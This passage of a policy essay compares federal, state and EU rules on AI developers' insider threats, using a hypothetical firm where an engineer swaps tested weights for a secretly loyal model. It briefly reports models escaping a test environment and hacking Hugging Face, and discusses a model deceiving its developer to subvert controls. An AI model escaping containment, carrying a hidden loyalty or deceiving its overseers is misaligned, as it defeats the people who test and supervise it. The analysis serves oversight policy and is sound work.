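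Vought's January memorandum advises agencies that still want an SBOM from a cloud supplier to specify that it must describe the environment running in production. The same term in an AI contract would cover the model answering users, which may differ from the one the company approved.

### Current terms for buying AI

Federal terms for AI have so far focused on data, foreign control and political neutrality. The General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft contract clause in March 2026 and a much narrower one in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version applies only when a language model processes government data. That version exempts models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models that are incidental to what the agency is buying.

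The June draft would pass duties down to the company that trained the model, even if the agency bought the model through someone else. This improves on the software form, which covered only the producer of the final product. But the duties don't include a release attestation, and the draft says contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. This exemption wouldn't rule out hash checks, since a hash reveals nothing about the weights.

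One duty could apply to a hidden loyalty. Contractors would have to ensure that a model is developed and monitored according to "unbiased AI principles", which include truthfulness and not manipulating answers to favour ideological dogmas. A model that secretly promoted a politician would probably violate these principles. The agency would first have to detect the violation, then give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix it. If the contractor did not fix it and the agency ended the contract, the contractor would owe the reasonable cost of removing the system.

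GSA asked the public whether the clause deals adequately with foreign ownership or control, where changes to a model could covertly affect the government's data or decisions. This question comes close to the insider problem, but an American engineer at an American-owned company could make the same changes. Comments closed in August, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final clause.

### State laws

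California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

The word "unauthorised" limits the provision, because a change that the chief executive orders is arguably authorised. The definition of catastrophic risk limits it further, since it requires a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a few kinds of event such as a cyberattack or a model evading control. A model that quietly favoured one politician might never meet that definition.

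SB 53 also comes close to creating a release attestation without a signature. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If Larkspur's framework promised that two departments approve every release, skipping the second approval could put the company in breach of the law. But an analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers weakened this part before passing it, exempting reasonable statements made in good faith and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which a company of Larkspur's size could easily pay.

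The law also covers models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, notes that both these summaries and reports of safety incidents are exempt from public-records requests. State officials could therefore know about risks that customers and outside researchers do not.

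Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Altered weights count only if they lead to death or injury. If Larkspur found the engineer's swap and restored the tested model before anyone was hurt, it would not have to report the incident to California under that category. Mayer Brown (2025) describes another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A secretly loyal model might deceive honest staff in this way, but if the company's leaders had planted the loyalty, it would be harder to argue that the model was deceiving the developer.

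California's SB 53 had an early test in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). So even a law written for frontier developers can have definitions that exclude a serious incident at one of them.

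Whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints about these late changes. An engineer asked to run an unexplained training job might not qualify. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. This exception is sensible because the insider could be a leader.

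New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. That power could matter more than the Act's text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York copied its framework requirements, including those on cybersecurity and internal governance, from California.

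The copying seems to have removed a provision from New York's law that suited insider cases well. Before the amendment, according to the National Law Review, reportable incidents included a critical failure of controls that limit who can modify a frontier model. The engineer's swap at Larkspur could have been reportable then even if nobody was hurt.

Both states require a public report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer must put in New York's version:

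- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- supported languages and types of output;
- intended uses and restrictions on use.

Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can meet this requirement without identifying which weights were tested. New York's new office could perhaps close that gap by requiring a hash of those weights, if its rulemaking power extends that far.

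Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes the three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### European rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about insiders. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, has signatories run background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. The training data checks address tampering before evaluation, which hash checks cannot detect.

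Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show some other way that it meets the binding requirements of the AI Act. The Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, but that means giving up much more than one government's contracts.

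The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It will apply to the apps people use to access a model, but mostly not to a model offered purely as an online service. Its main duties begin in December 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary; supports the binding AI Act | Main duties from December 2027 |
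| Insider threats | Framework covers unauthorised changes to weights by internal parties | Framework requirements copied from California | Background checks, staff training and checks on training data | General protection against unauthorised access |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state, normally quarterly | Risk summaries every three months | Uncertain for a model used only internally | Not covered |
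| False statements | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | AI Act fines for misleading the Commission | Fines for misleading regulators |
| Outside audit | Not required; developers disclose any outside evaluators | Not required; developers disclose any outside evaluators | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Required for some higher-risk products |
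| Whistleblowers | Protects employees with safety duties, not contractors | Version before the amendment banned retaliation | EU whistleblower law, plus a promise not to retaliate | General EU whistleblower law |

None of the four requires an outsider to compare the tested weights with the deployed weights. The EU code comes closest because it brings in outside evaluators, but a developer could give them one set of weights and deploy another.

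GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law by a group of policy researchers, defends the law's basic approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify what they say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough. The two positions differ less than they seem to on insider threats, because disclosure there would be worth very little unless officials regularly checked it against a company's logs.

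### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The main bill in the autumn of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In October, Politico published a confidential draft of another bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

Anthropic's draft would create a system of independent evaluators who register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine both a developer and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours after finishing the assessment.

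The periodic examination of the company could help guard against insiders, because an evaluator could look at who approves releases and who can change training data. But the evaluators' duty to report is much narrower. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An evaluator who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might have no duty to tell anyone in government.

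Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to rewrite part of the bill after the criticism. The draft would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny, so its narrow list of risks could replace state provisions that name internal parties.

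### What developers already publish

Frontier developers have described some of their insider controls without being legally required to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how much data could leave its secure systems. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service that can require several people to approve an employee's access to sensitive resources, including weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets stronger protections against theft for models with more dangerous capabilities.

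These measures are mainly meant to stop people from copying the weights. A limit on outgoing data would not stop an engineer who retrains a model and leaves it in place. Anthropic's 2025 security standard also excluded what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had continuing access to systems that process weights or could request more access. The engineer at Larkspur would probably have been one of them.

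The system cards that developers publish with their models report test results at length, but they generally don't include the hash of the tested weights or identify who approved the release. A reader of such a card can't confirm that the tested model is the one now in use.

A rule could therefore add controls on changes to a model, and evidence that those controls worked for a particular release. It could also make it harder for developers to drop their promises. Developers could previously rewrite their frameworks whenever they liked, but under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

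### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government that can require safeguards from a developer can also make other demands. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history updated through mid-November.

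Hegseth acted under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

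On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. The Pentagon's reasons included Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever.

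The government has a real concern, because an army can't rely on a model that might refuse an order after the next update. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Here the government treated a supplier's own leadership as the possible threat, whereas the software rules treated suppliers as victims of attack.

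Anthropic's lawyer argued that a buyer who doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include openly enforcing restrictions in a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the CCIA, a technology industry association, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

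On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December.

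The dissent's distinction would suit a rule against tampering, because a hidden loyalty is deceptive by definition, while a buyer can read and reject a published restriction. A rule limited to undisclosed changes would still apply to the engineer, the release group and the chief executive at Larkspur. It would give officials no grounds for punishing a company over its stated terms, whereas the majority's reading lets the government act without evidence of deception.

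That reading could also discourage developers from keeping honest records. If Larkspur gave an agency a full list of the people who can alter its weights, the list would help an auditor, but it would also document the ability that the Pentagon cited against Anthropic. Larkspur would be safer giving its evidence to an independent evaluator who told the agency only whether the hashes matched.

Hash checks would have resolved only part of this dispute. The Pentagon could have used them to confirm that the Claude it was running was the version it had tested, but not to learn what Anthropic would put in the next version or to settle whether the company should have accepted the contract term.

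Officials who can exclude a developer from government business could even privately ask it to give a model a hidden loyalty to them, and the company's leaders might agree. A federal attestation would be a poor defence, since the officials who received it would already know it was false. They would find it harder to silence an evaluator who answered to a court, a state regulator or a foreign regulator.

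### How long a rule lasts

OMB issued the software signing requirement in September 2022 and withdrew it in January 2026, without a vote in Congress. Morrison Foerster observes that the withdrawal memorandum was four paragraphs long. The common form had been available for only 22 months by then. A developer that needs two years to rebuild its release process could reasonably wait to see whether such a rule survives the next election.

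GSA's clause changed even faster. The March draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, much like the term Anthropic had refused. The June draft dropped this term after companies objected. Anthropic and its customers may welcome the change, but officials could restore the term just as quickly.

A purchasing regulation would last longer than a memorandum, because officials normally have to publish a proposal and take comments before they change it. The same slow process has kept the software attestation rule from being issued. Statutes last longest, though lawmakers can weaken them before they take effect, as New York's did, and Congress can override state law. An American president cannot change European law, so it could still bind a company that sells in both markets if the American rules were withdrawn.

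Durability also has drawbacks. A statute that fixed today's method of hashing weights might not suit models that keep learning after release. Lawmakers could write the duty into the statute, such as having an outsider confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and let a regulator update the method.

### Signs that a rule binds

The clearest sign that such rules reach frontier AI developers would be a developer postponing a release because it couldn't produce a required record. A company would be unlikely to accept a costly delay for a rule it could ignore. A penalty for a false statement about internal controls would also be good evidence, especially if nobody had yet been harmed and the company had friends in government.

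Some evidence may come from California's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incident reports on 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have had none, the definitions might have excluded them, or companies might not have reported them. A regulator could find out which by picking a few of a company's models, including some used only internally, and comparing the company's filings with its training and approval logs.

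New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. The unit's first document requests will show whether it asks only for the published framework or also for the underlying records. The law binds a developer if it makes the developer hand over logs that its leaders would rather keep private, but not if the developer can refuse and keep releasing models without consequences.
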